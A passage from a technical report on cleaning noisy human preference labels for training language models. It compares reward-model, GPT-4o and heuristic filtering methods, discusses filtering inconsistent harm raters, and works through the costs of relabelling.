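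Some cleaning methods ask GPT-4o which answer is better. Others use reward models to find labels that look wrong, and the rest select data by features of the text, such as the complexity of the request. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the finished model's answers.

| Training data and method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
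| Uncleaned | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Pairs removed by majority vote of six reward models | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Labels flipped by the same vote | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Pairs removed by GPT-4o | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| 6,000 pairs with the most complex requests | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Uncleaned, with the noise-corrected loss | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |

Removing pairs by majority vote was the only method that beat uncleaned data on all four datasets. Across all five language models, it raised the average score in 15 of 20 cases. Removing suspicious pairs also beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. When Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the vote marked in HelpSteer2, many had poor requests, such as a bare greeting or a demand for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping a label does not fix a poor request, and some of the marked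 labels were already correct.

The noise-corrected loss did worse than ordinary DPO on every uncleaned dataset. Yeh and Li list no flip rate among their training settings, so a poorly chosen rate may be part of the reason. Adding majority-vote removal raised the corrected loss's score on all four datasets, but the score was still below that of ordinary DPO with the same cleaning.

The researchers recommend removing 20% to 30% of the data when a method requires a fixed share. Their scores don't clearly support this, because removing only 10% gave the highest average score in four of eight cases for the two methods they tested at different removal levels. They also report how often an AI judge found the model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as the one trained on the original data. This counts ties as successes, so a figure above 50% doesn't necessarily mean an improvement.

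Another weakness of the benchmark is that reward models cleaned the data and a different reward model graded the results, and these models may share preferences. Yeh and Li checked the AI judge against people on only 50 examples. They also had no known correct labels, so they could not count how many bad labels each method found or how many good ones it removed. They suggest building a benchmark with partly verified labels. For code, pairs of tested programs could supply such labels.

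None of the 13 methods uses information about who gave a label, so they can find suspicious pairs in a dataset with no record of its raters. But the results don't show whether dropping a flagged rater's labels would help.

### When removing raters changes the verdict

Dropping all of a rater's labels also removes that person's opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. The filtering flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm, which may be because it removed those raters' opinions.

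Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering. But if the two halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The filter may have removed noise. People with no settled opinion, or who react to wording, may give lower scores for no good reason. One person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version of the same request at 0. The researchers found that age, politics, religion and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which is evidence that the filter didn't mainly remove one demographic group.

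Alternatively, the filter may have removed people with a more permissive view of harm, whatever their background. This is plausible because of how it measures inconsistency. For each subject, such as self-harm, it divides the variation in a rater's scores by the variation expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. A rater who gives mild and severe requests about self-harm very different scores gets a high ratio and looks inconsistent, so the filter may favour raters who condemn every request on the subject over those who make careful distinctions.

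The simulations in the appendix leave it unclear whether a developer should filter out inconsistent raters. With panels of five raters, using only the consistent half of the pool flipped the verdict on 17 requests compared with using the whole pool, and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. Removing half the pool at random would also change some close verdicts, so random halves would be a useful comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters by consistency improves a reward model.

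A developer can get better evidence about flagged raters by showing them exact repeats and clear-cut items. If they repeat their verdicts and get the clear cases right, they probably hold a different view, and their labels should stay. If they contradict themselves on identical items, it is easier to justify giving their labels less weight or removing them. Telling a different view from an error is rarely a problem for code correctness, because the tests show who was right. However, a low score on code does not justify dropping the same person's safety labels.

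### A decision rule by type of error

| Type of error | What to do about the rater | What to do with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random, across all tasks | Give feedback and retest; remove the rater if the guessing continues | Weight them, or correct the loss with ε from check items; drop them if the rater was close to chance |
| Confined to one language or subject | Move the rater to work that meets the panel's standard | Relabel or drop that subject only |
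| Systematic, in favour of one kind of answer | Explain the habit and retest on items where it gives the wrong answer | Relabel the pairs that the habit could affect; do not use the corrected loss |
| Copied from an AI system | Apply the project's rule on AI use, with removal for repeated concealment | Mark them as AI labels; keep code labels that tests confirm; relabel tone, safety and taste |

Flipping all of a rater's labels is justified only when the developer knows why they are reversed, for example that the software swapped two buttons. If programs and tests already exist, running them is better than paying another person to judge correctness.

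### What relabelling 10,000 labels costs

Suppose ten raters each gave 1,000 of a project's 10,000 labels, and two of them turn out to have guessed half the time. Their flip rate ε is 0.25, so about 500 of their 2,000 labels are reversed. By the earlier rule for random errors, each of their labels is worth (1 − 2ε)², or a quarter, as much as a careful rater's label.

Ghafouri and colleagues use $0.50 per label as an illustrative price. Comparing two programs takes longer, so at 6.8 minutes per pair and $15 an hour, one label costs $1.70.

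| Action | Worth in careful labels | Cost at $0.50 | Cost at $1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything at equal weight | 8,100 | $0 | $0 |
| Drop the 2,000 labels | 8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Keep them at half weight | 8,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Replace the 2,000 labels | 10,000 | $1,000 | $3,400 |
| Replace all 10,000 labels | 10,000 | $5,000 | $17,000 |

Dropping the flagged raters' labels is slightly worse than keeping them at full weight, because even raters who guess half the time provide some information. Giving those labels less weight costs nothing and recovers part of the loss. Replacing all 10,000 labels costs five times as much as replacing only the flagged raters' 2,000, and gains nothing more if the other eight raters were careful. The developer could also spend the $1,000 replacement budget on labels for 2,000 new pairs and keep the old labels at half weight, which would give a dataset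 worth 10,500 careful labels.

The calculation changes when errors are systematic. Suppose the two raters judged well in general but always chose the polished program over the working one in one language. That language makes up 400 of the 10,000 pairs, and the two raters supplied half the labels for those pairs. Replacing their 200 labels would cost $100 at the lower price or $340 at the higher one, and most labels in that language would again favor the working program.

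An AI model can reduce the cost of relabelling by picking out suspicious pairs first. Yeh and Li put the cost of having GPT-4o judge all of HH-RLHF at about $350, or around $4 for 2,000 pairs. If such a screen caught 80% of the half-guessing raters' 500 reversed labels and wrongly picked out 20% of their 1,500 good ones, the developer would relabel 700 pairs for $350 instead of 2,000 for $1,000. The roughly 100 reversed labels left would not be a random sample, because the screen is most likely to miss pairs that the AI model misjudges.
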